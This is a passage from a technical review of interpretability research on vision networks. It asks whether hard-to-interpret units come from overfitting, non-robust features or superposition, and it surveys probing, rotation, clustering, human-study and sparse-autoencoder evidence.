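Some features remain meaningful even when a network memorises its training data. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained an Inception-v3 on 5,640 photographs of textures, once with true labels and once with random ones. They then tried to predict simple properties of each photograph, such as how much orange it contained, from a weighted sum of the activity in an early layer. A small error means the layer represents the property in a form that is easy to read.

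| Property | Error with true labels | Error with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of cyan | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| Energy (a measure of texture) | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Amount of orange | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Correlation (a measure of texture) | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The memorising network did better on two properties and worse on the other two. Both networks did much better than an untrained one, whose errors were in the hundreds of thousands or higher. Training therefore produces readable information about colour and texture even when the labels are meaningless, probably because this information helps the network tell photographs apart.

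The damage appears deeper in the network. Graziani and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST and tried to predict the area of each digit. Shuffling the labels made no difference in the first layer, but its effect grew with depth. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) summarised each layer's activity as a small number of patterns and measured how much accuracy remained. In deep layers, memorising networks lost more accuracy than others, so a few patterns were not enough to describe those layers' activity.

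If ordinary overfitting works in the same way, it should produce unclear units mainly in later layers. It would then be a poor explanation for the vague units in GoogLeNet's mixed3b, a fairly early layer. Overfitting could contribute to the collages in the last layers, but superposition should also cause more mixing there.

However, Morcos and colleagues, Graziani and colleagues, and Attri and Guth did not ask people to interpret single units. A weighted sum of many units can predict the amount of orange in a picture even if no single unit responds to orange. To find out whether memorising makes units hard to interpret, someone would have to visualise or label the units of networks trained with increasing shares of random labels. A positive result would show only that extreme overfitting can have this effect, since most ImageNet photographs have sensible labels.

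### How units change during training

If overfitting made units hard to interpret, they should become less clear late in a long training run, when the network has had more opportunity to memorise its images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* follows an AlexNet as it trains on scenes. Detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units settled much earlier, including one that responded to snowy mountains by step 2,446. Networks trained from three other random starts had similar numbers of detectors at the end.

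Zimmermann and colleagues found a clearer decline using their automatic interpretability score. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and scored its units after each one. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 during the first epoch, with the largest gains in later layers, then fell over the rest of training while accuracy kept rising.

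Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors that help a little with many images, and later replaces them with more complicated ones that are harder for people to recognise. An early detector might respond to blue, for instance, which makes a fish more likely. The photographs that most strongly activated the units whose scores fell furthest fit this explanation, but the researchers present it only as a hypothesis.

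Overfitting does not explain the start of the decline well. When the score peaked, the network had seen each photograph only once, while Attri and Guth's networks needed more than 30 passes to memorise random labels on CIFAR-10. Memorisation could still contribute to the later decline, since test accuracy can improve while the gap between training and test accuracy widens. Plotting the score against that gap, instead of against accuracy alone, would show whether the two are related.

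### Methods that reduce overfitting

If overfitting causes unclear units, methods that reduce it should make units clearer. Dropout, which silences random units during training, has had mixed results. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that removing dropout from AlexNet's fully connected layers lowered accuracy on new images from about 50.0 to 49.2 per cent. The last convolutional layer then contained fewer object detectors but more texture detectors. This slightly supports the overfitting explanation, at least for objects. But dropout had the opposite effect when Zhou and colleagues applied it to the convolutional layer itself, because it forced the units there to share information.

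Dropout may change how a network stores what it has memorised more than it prevents memorising. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled digits while silencing 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the units at each step. After training, they could delete about that share of a network's units without harming accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they deleted more. Each network seems to have stored just enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout used in its training.

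In the experiments of Morcos and colleagues, batch normalisation made networks more resistant to the deletion of units, as networks that generalise well tend to be. It also made their units less selective for single classes. In AlexNet, it reduced the number of concepts that units matched, although accuracy on new images rose slightly. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* suggests that this happens because rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's activity, so that features no longer line up with single units. Units can therefore become less clear for reasons unrelated to overfitting, even in a network that does better on new images.

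### Storing training examples instead of features

A toy model gives a more exact idea of what an overfitted layer might contain. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) adapted the network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. Their version has 10,000 features and two hidden units. Each feature is absent from 99.9 per cent of the examples, so a typical example contains about ten features. They trained the network on a fixed set of T examples, instead of the endless supply of new examples used for the original.

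With a large training set, the network stored five features in the shape of a pentagon and ignored almost all the others. With a small one, the features' directions looked disordered because the network had stored whole training examples in superposition instead of features. Each example had its own direction, and these directions were spaced evenly round a circle.

To measure this, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each training example received. If **h**_i is the hidden activity for example i, and **ĥ**_i points the same way but has length 1, the example's share is

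D_i = |**h**_i|² / Σ_j (**ĥ**_i·**h**_j)²

For T examples of equal length spaced evenly around a circle, this comes to 2/T, so a hundred examples would each get 0.02 of a dimension. The network can pack examples this tightly because each input is a single training example, so two examples never occur together and interfere as two features can.

A researcher would find no pattern in either hidden unit of such a network. About half of the hundred examples would excite the unit and the other half would inhibit it, and the examples in each half would have nothing in common. Yet the layer would have no spare capacity. In this model, overfitting makes units unclear by leaving the layer with too little capacity, not too much.

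In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn varied how rare the features were and found that the network switched to storing features once each one had occurred roughly ten times in the training set. With the original settings, that means about 10,000 examples. If something similar held for ImageNet, which has about 1,200 photographs per class, most features that help to identify a class would be common enough to learn properly, and only rare details would be left to memorise.

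The exact point of the switch may depend on how training proceeds. In informal results from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a memorising solution still fitted the training data best with up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond about 1,000 examples, however, this solution stored clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. A unit that helps store such clusters might seem to partly represent a concept, since the examples in each cluster share some features.

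There is also a sign of this shift within a single training run. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer represents with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the layer's activity as a few active directions from a large learned set. If direction i accounts for a share p_i of the total activity, the number of effective features is

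F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one accounts for 70 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to a network learning to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can answer new ones. The number of effective features dropped sharply when this network began to generalise, as one would expect if it had replaced stored examples with a rule.

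Neither network is an image classifier, and Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to real models. One could look for the effect in a classifier by comparing each unit's response to training photographs with its response to new photographs of the same classes. A unit that stores examples should respond more strongly to the training photographs, while a unit that detects both cats and cars should respond about equally to old and new photographs of each.

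### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Patterns that mean nothing to people can still help a network classify new images. This is the main objection to the overfitting explanation, which assumes that they do not. Ilyas and others demonstrated it in 2019. They altered photographs very slightly so that a trained classifier mistook each one for a different class, then labeled each photograph with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these photographs, and it classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance.

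The labels in this training set looked wrong to a person, so the new network must have learned patterns in the slight alterations to the images. These patterns also applied to real photographs of cats. Ilyas and others call them non-robust features because a tiny change to an image can add or remove them.

A unit that responds to a non-robust feature would look patternless, since its dataset examples would have nothing visible in common. But it would be neither overfitted nor surplus, because the feature helps to classify new images and deleting the unit would reduce accuracy. This fits the finding that more accurate networks tend to have less interpretable units. However, the experiment tested whole networks, so it does not show how many unclear units respond to non-robust features. A non-robust feature might also be spread so thinly over a layer that no single unit represents it.

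Elhage and colleagues ask whether non-robust features might result from superposition. If the direction for "cat" overlaps slightly with those of many other features, a small change in each of those features could add up to a large false reading for "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports this in toy models, where the number of features per dimension and vulnerability to such changes were correlated at about 0.99. But the models differed in how rare their features were, and rarity could also affect vulnerability in other ways.

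### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training can test these ideas. At each step, a program slightly alters the training images so that the network misclassifies them, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. Non-robust features become unreliable, so the network must rely more on patterns that survive small changes. Adversarial training should therefore make units clearer if non-robust features are a major cause of unclear units, and it should reduce superposition if superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes.

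Bereska and colleagues tested the second prediction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The result depended on how much capacity the network had for the task. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features up to twofold on tasks with two classes, but often reduced it on tasks with ten, by up to 60 per cent. Networks with one hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

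The gains in wide networks are evidence of spare capacity, because ordinary training had left room in those networks for extra features. But they do not show that this spare capacity consisted of unclear units. Bereska and colleagues counted features and did not ask whether people could interpret the units, and a layer may represent more features while its units become either clearer or more mixed.

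Adversarial training has also reduced the number of features in a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 on the same text, one of them adversarially. On a task of working out which of two people a sentence referred to, the adversarially trained copy had 1,196 active features and the other had 1,612. Elimadi cites earlier work in which the features that adversarial training removed were mostly non-robust. But the adversarially trained copy's computation was not always simpler. Reproducing most of the behaviour took about the same number of connections in both models, while reproducing nearly all of it took far fewer in the adversarially trained one.

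In the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, visualisations of units in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people more than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, but its units were about as easy to judge from photographs as those of the other networks. Adversarial training seems to have improved the visualisations more than the units. This counts against the idea that most unclear units detect non-robust features, although the test used photographs from the extremes of each unit's range, so it could have missed a difference in the units' ordinary responses.

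## What directions across units reveal about unclear units

Deleting units shows how much a network depends on them, but not what information they carry. Another test of the explanations is to look for directions (weighted combinations of a layer's units) that are clearer than the individual units. If unclear units are waste, combining them should yield nothing clearer, but if they are mixtures, the right combinations should separate what each unit mixes.

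For example, suppose unit A responds to cats and cars, and unit B responds to cats and boats, each with a strength of 1. Neither unit has a single meaning. But A + B is 2 for a cat and only 1 for a car or a boat, so a later unit with a threshold of 1.5 could respond only to cats.

This test can show that unclear units carry usable information, but not that the network needs all of them. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found clear directions in a layer of 2,048 units when 20 would have been enough. So clear directions are evidence against idle units, but not against every form of spare capacity.

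### Are single units special?

In 2013, Szegedy and others compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random combinations of units, and found the two sets equally easy to interpret. If they are right, a single unit is an arbitrary place to look for meaning, and there is little point in asking why a particular one is unclear.

Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They chose a random rotation Q and replaced the layer's activity f(x) with Qf(x). If g is the rest of the network, reversing the rotation leaves the output unchanged:

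g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

But the rotated axes matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts in Network Dissection than the original units. The number of concepts fell as Bau and colleagues gradually increased the rotation.

The two studies may disagree because they used different tests. The few images that respond most strongly along any direction will often have something in common, whereas Network Dissection checks a direction against labelled regions across a whole collection of images.

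The rotation experiment shows that units are clearer than random directions, but other directions may be clearer still. In a layer of 256 units, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, so the two are almost perpendicular. Random rotation would therefore almost never find a clear direction that combined, say, five particular units, and finding one takes a deliberate search.

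### A car detector that feeds dog units

Olah and colleagues followed the weights from one layer to the next and found units that mix features. One unit in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs.

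Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units for more important tasks. Mixed units first appear in the network's visualisations at mixed4d, the layer that receives the car feature.

This circuit is hard to explain by half-formed concepts, because the network had a clear car detector before it mixed cars with dogs. The mixed units also don't look idle or overfitted, since they carry information about two common kinds of object. The weights show that the network mixed the features, but they don't show that a shortage of units was the reason. Chance could also have put cars and dogs on the same units. This is also a single example, which Olah and colleagues chose because it was striking.

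*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* looks for indirect signs of superposition throughout GoogLeNet. If features overlap, one that is irrelevant to a unit may still excite it through some connections and inhibit it through others, with the two effects largely cancelling out. The same image should then have this effect on many units. For each of 20 random units per layer, the researchers listed the m images with the greatest total of excitation and inhibition from the layer below. They then calculated

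U = number of different images on all the lists / 20m

U is 1 if no image appears on more than one list, and 0.05 if all the lists are the same. When the researchers listed the images that activated each unit most, U stayed near 1 throughout the network. When they listed the images with the most excitation and inhibition, U fell substantially in the deeper layers, as superposition predicts. However, this result is only suggestive, because an image that produces a lot of activity in the layer below could affect every unit strongly even without superposition.

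### Directions that score higher than units

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for clearer directions and scored them automatically. They used 256 units from an early part of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10:

1. They averaged each unit's activity over all positions, so that each image gave a list of 256 numbers.
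2. They sorted these lists into clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction.
3. For each unit and each direction, they took the five images that activated it most, and used a program to score how similar those images looked.

The top images were more alike for the directions than for the units, whether the researchers used 128, 256 or 512 clusters. The directions also scored higher in an automated version of the photograph-choosing task, even when the photographs produced only moderate activity.

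Klindt and colleagues then split the units into the 128 with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest, and searched for directions within each half. Directions from the less clear units scored about as high as those from the clearer ones, and both sets scored higher than the units they came from. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unclear units are waste, because clustering should have found much less if the lower half contained only noise.

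Klindt and colleagues also added the activity of every possible pair of units and checked whether each sum was clearer than the clearer unit in the pair. Most sums were less clear, but a good fraction were clearer, and the lowest-scoring units gained the most. Part of that gain may be due to chance, since each unit's result came from the best of 255 possible partners.

The method may also favour clusters. K-means groups images that produce similar activity, and in an early layer such images tend to look alike. A score based on visual similarity therefore tends to be high for clusters, even if the network doesn't use them. Klindt and colleagues found that clusters were also clearer than single voxels in human brain scans. A voxel is a small block of tissue containing many neurons, so the advantage of clusters isn't specific to networks that are short of units.

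### Testing directions on people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared units and directions in three experiments, for which they recruited 560 people. They chose 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found a related direction for each one. To do this, they took the 300 images that activated a unit most and recorded the activity of its whole layer in a table A, with one row per image. They then approximated the table as

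A ≈ ZDᵀ

where D contains ten directions, Z gives the strength of each direction in each image, and neither contains negative numbers. From the ten, they picked the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

Participants did the same photograph-choosing task as in the earlier human studies of single units. In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues tried to match the kinds of object in the strongly and weakly activating images to prevent a possible shortcut. If all the weakly activating reference images show monkeys, for example, a participant can choose the new image without a monkey. The third experiment added feature visualisations to the photographs.

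| Experiment | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Photographs of similar kinds of object | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs and feature visualisations | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions did significantly better in all three experiments, and their advantage was larger in deeper layers. Assuming every wrong answer was a guess, participants in the second experiment recognised the right image without guessing in about 52 per cent of trials for units and 70 per cent for directions. Matching the kinds of object did not change the advantage by a statistically significant amount, though for many units the researchers could match only broad categories.

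The greater advantage in deep layers fits the theory that superposition mainly affects rare, specific features. It also suggests that many units respond to more than their clearest component. But Colin and colleagues did not count how many of the 80 units were mixtures. They kept only one of the ten directions for each unit, so the other nine could have been clear or meaningless. They also caution that the task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, which only loosely indicates whether people understand the feature.

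A clear direction might still play no part in the network's decisions. To check this, Colin and colleagues set each unit or direction to zero and measured how far the class score fell for the images that activated it most. Removing a direction lowered the score significantly more than removing a unit, except in the earliest of the network's four blocks. This suggests that the network uses the information along these directions. However, a direction can combine the activity of many units, and the researchers had chosen directions that were often strongly active, so removing one may just have removed more activity.

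### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions on the assumption that only a few features are present at any one position in an image. It takes the list **x** of all the units' activity at that position and approximates it as

**x̂** = **b** + Σ f_i **d**_i

Here **d**_i is a learned direction, f_i is how strongly it is active, and **b** is a constant. The network calculates each f_i from **x** and sets it to zero if the result would be negative. In a common version, training minimises

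loss = |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σ f_i |**d**_i|

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises activity, so the network learns directions that can approximate a typical **x** with only a few active. A larger λ makes the approximation sparser but less accurate.

To see why this can separate a mixture, imagine a layer of two units in which cats always produce the activity (4, 3). Describing a cat with the two original units makes the second term 4 + 3 = 7, leaving out λ. A single direction of length 1, (0.8, 0.6), reproduces (4, 3) with an activity of 5, so the term is only 5. If cats are common enough, training will tend to learn a direction for them.

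The researcher chooses how many directions the autoencoder can learn, usually several times the number of units, so finding more directions than units is not evidence of superposition. Some directions may never become active, and a single feature may be split across several others.

Klindt and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the ResNet layer they had studied. Its directions scored higher than the units but lower than the k-means clusters, which fits the suspicion that the score favours clusters.

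### Curve detectors missing from the units

GoogLeNet's curve detectors provide a better test, because researchers already know a lot about them. These units respond to curves at different angles but leave some angles uncovered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and tested the resulting directions with artificial curves. Some directions closely matched the known units, while others responded to curves at the missing angles. The network therefore represented these angles using combinations of units.

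The same method also split some puzzling units:

- Unit 44 in the second layer was one that the researchers who catalogued GoogLeNet had been unable to place in any family. Gorton's autoencoder divided it into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns.
- Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated a general boundary detector from one for the edge of fur.
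- Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder found a direction for each angle, along with a third that still responded to both. As Gorton increased the penalty on activity, the third direction weakened and the other two strengthened.

Unit 44 is the most useful example here because experienced researchers had failed to interpret it. It turned out to carry several simple kinds of information, so it was neither unused nor tied to chance details of particular photographs. Gorton also checked images at ten levels of activity, not just the strongest. But Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents these cases as examples, without a systematic count.

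*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examines the later layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, where mixed units are more common. Its autoencoders learn 16 directions for every unit. At each position, they keep only the 32 strongest directions and set the rest to zero. This limits activity without a penalty, so the loss contains only the approximation error. The results include directions for animals facing left or right, parts of animals, colours, and features of particular kinds of dog.

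In one example, directions for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b fed a direction for animal faces in mixed4c, which in turn fed directions for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Such examples show that recognisable directions exist in the layers with many mixed units. But Bozoukov does not report how many of the directions were clear overall, and trained the autoencoders only on the ten positions with the strongest activity in each image, so they could miss much of what a unit does where activity is weaker.

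### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Other methods start from a single mixed unit and trace which earlier units activate it in each image. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, units for fur and whiskers should activate it in images of cats, and units for wheels and windows should activate it in images of cars. *PURE*, a 2024 paper by Dreyer and colleagues, takes the images that activate a unit most and groups them by which units in earlier layers contributed most to its response. Each group then defines a "virtual" unit with its own connections. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, this separated mixed units better than grouping the images by the network's activity.

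Hesse and colleagues went further in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) by rearranging a network's weights to replace one mixed channel with several, each for one concept. Their method applies to channels whose concepts produce distinct patterns of activity in the previous layer, so its successes do not show how many unclear units could be split this way.

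Some clear units also receive input from distinct groups of units, so a successful split does not prove that a unit was a mixture. Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head detector in GoogLeNet that combines a pathway for left-facing heads with one for right-facing heads. Grouping its images by input would probably separate the two pathways, although "dog's head" describes the whole unit well. To show that a unit is a mixture, a researcher also has to show that no single description fits all the groups of images.

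If mixing results from a shortage of units, it should harm very small networks most. Hollard and colleagues report in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) that designs which reduce interference between features can improve accuracy in networks with fewer than 1.5 million weights. This suggests that sharing units lowers accuracy when there are few of them, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the units were easier for people to interpret.

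### Clear directions in untrained networks

One control casts doubt on all these searches. When Klindt and colleagues repeated their analysis on an untrained network with random weights, the clusters were again easier to predict than the units. They report that Bricken and others found the same thing in 2023 when testing whether untrained models also contain directions that are clearer than single units.

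Random weights preserve some of the structure of an image. Two mostly blue photographs, for example, will produce similar activity in an untrained layer, and a clustering method can find that similarity. A clear direction may therefore reflect the images more than anything the network has learned.

In the untrained network, simple properties such as colour best predicted the responses of both directions and units, and training made class labels more useful predictors. But directions were clearer than units in both the untrained and trained networks, so this gap in clarity cannot by itself measure how much mixing training produced. Researchers would have to compare the size of the gap before and after training.

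This objection applies less to Gorton's curve detectors. Random weights might produce directions that respond to colour or brightness, but they are unlikely to produce a set that responds to curves at just the angles missing from a known family. A comparison with an untrained network would be more informative for unit 44, which the autoencoder split into simple gradients and contrasts.

These results don't rule out overfitting either. Gorton trained the autoencoders on GoogLeNet's responses to the same ImageNet photographs it had learned from, so some directions could in principle represent memorised details.

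### What the directions leave out

An autoencoder's approximation is never exact, and the error may matter to the network. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) estimated how much error a vision model can tolerate. They rounded the activity of DINOv3, a large model trained without human labels, more and more coarsely, and tested how well simple programs could still perform tasks with it. Classification accuracy hardly fell until about a fifth of the variation in the activity was lost. Estimates of the distance of objects kept 95 per cent of their accuracy only if no more than about a tenth was lost.

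These figures could overstate how well clear directions explain unclear units. Rounding spreads the error over the whole layer, but an autoencoder's errors might be concentrated in the units that are hardest to interpret. The autoencoder could then reproduce 80 or 90 per cent of a layer's activity with clear directions and still explain very little about those units. A separate figure for each unit would show whether this happens.

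The number of directions can also be misleading. Fel and colleagues argue that GoogLeNet's curve units and the directions from sparse autoencoders both split one continuous feature, the angle of a curve, into pieces. Their method looks for small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. It limits how many blocks are active at once but lets the directions within an active block vary freely.

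A single block covered curves at every angle. Fel and colleagues gave it 16 dimensions and examined how its activity changed as they rotated an artificial curve through an angle θ. Most of the variation followed three simple waves:

- 59 per cent followed cos θ and sin θ, which repeat after a full turn.
- 18 per cent followed cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which repeat after half a turn.
- 12 per cent followed cos 3θ and sin 3θ, which repeat after a third of a turn.

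Some units that seem to mix two features may therefore follow one component of a single continuous feature instead. Olah and colleagues had noticed curve units whose responses repeat after half a turn, so that each responds to curves facing in opposite directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that these units follow the second wave. If unit 359 is such a unit, the two separate curve directions that Gorton found could be a product of the method.

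Fel and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data whose true features were known, including circles, spheres and other curved shapes. A typical block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in a feature, depending on the version of the method, compared with about 53 per cent for a direction from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data matched the assumptions behind the blocks, so the result shows that single directions can miss much of a continuous feature but doesn't measure how common such features are. In DINOv3, though, the average block used two to four dimensions even when it had 16 available, which suggests that many features there are not single directions.

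### How many unclear units are mixtures

Nobody seems to have measured what share of unclear units are mixtures of clear features. Gorton and Bozoukov give examples of such mixtures. Colin and colleagues tested a broad sample of units and reported how well people recognised the images, but not how many units could be split. Klindt and colleagues divided their units at the median, so half were uninterpretable by definition. Mu and Andreas judged 31 per cent of the units they inspected to be mixed, but did not test whether those units could be split into clear directions.

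Measuring the share of unclear units that clear directions explain would require a random sample of unclear units from several layers. For each unit, researchers could calculate how much of its activity on new photographs can be explained by a few clear directions, then repeat the calculation in an untrained copy of the network. Silencing each direction in turn would show whether the network uses it. Units that remained unexplained would be the best candidates for other explanations, including spare capacity and overfitting.
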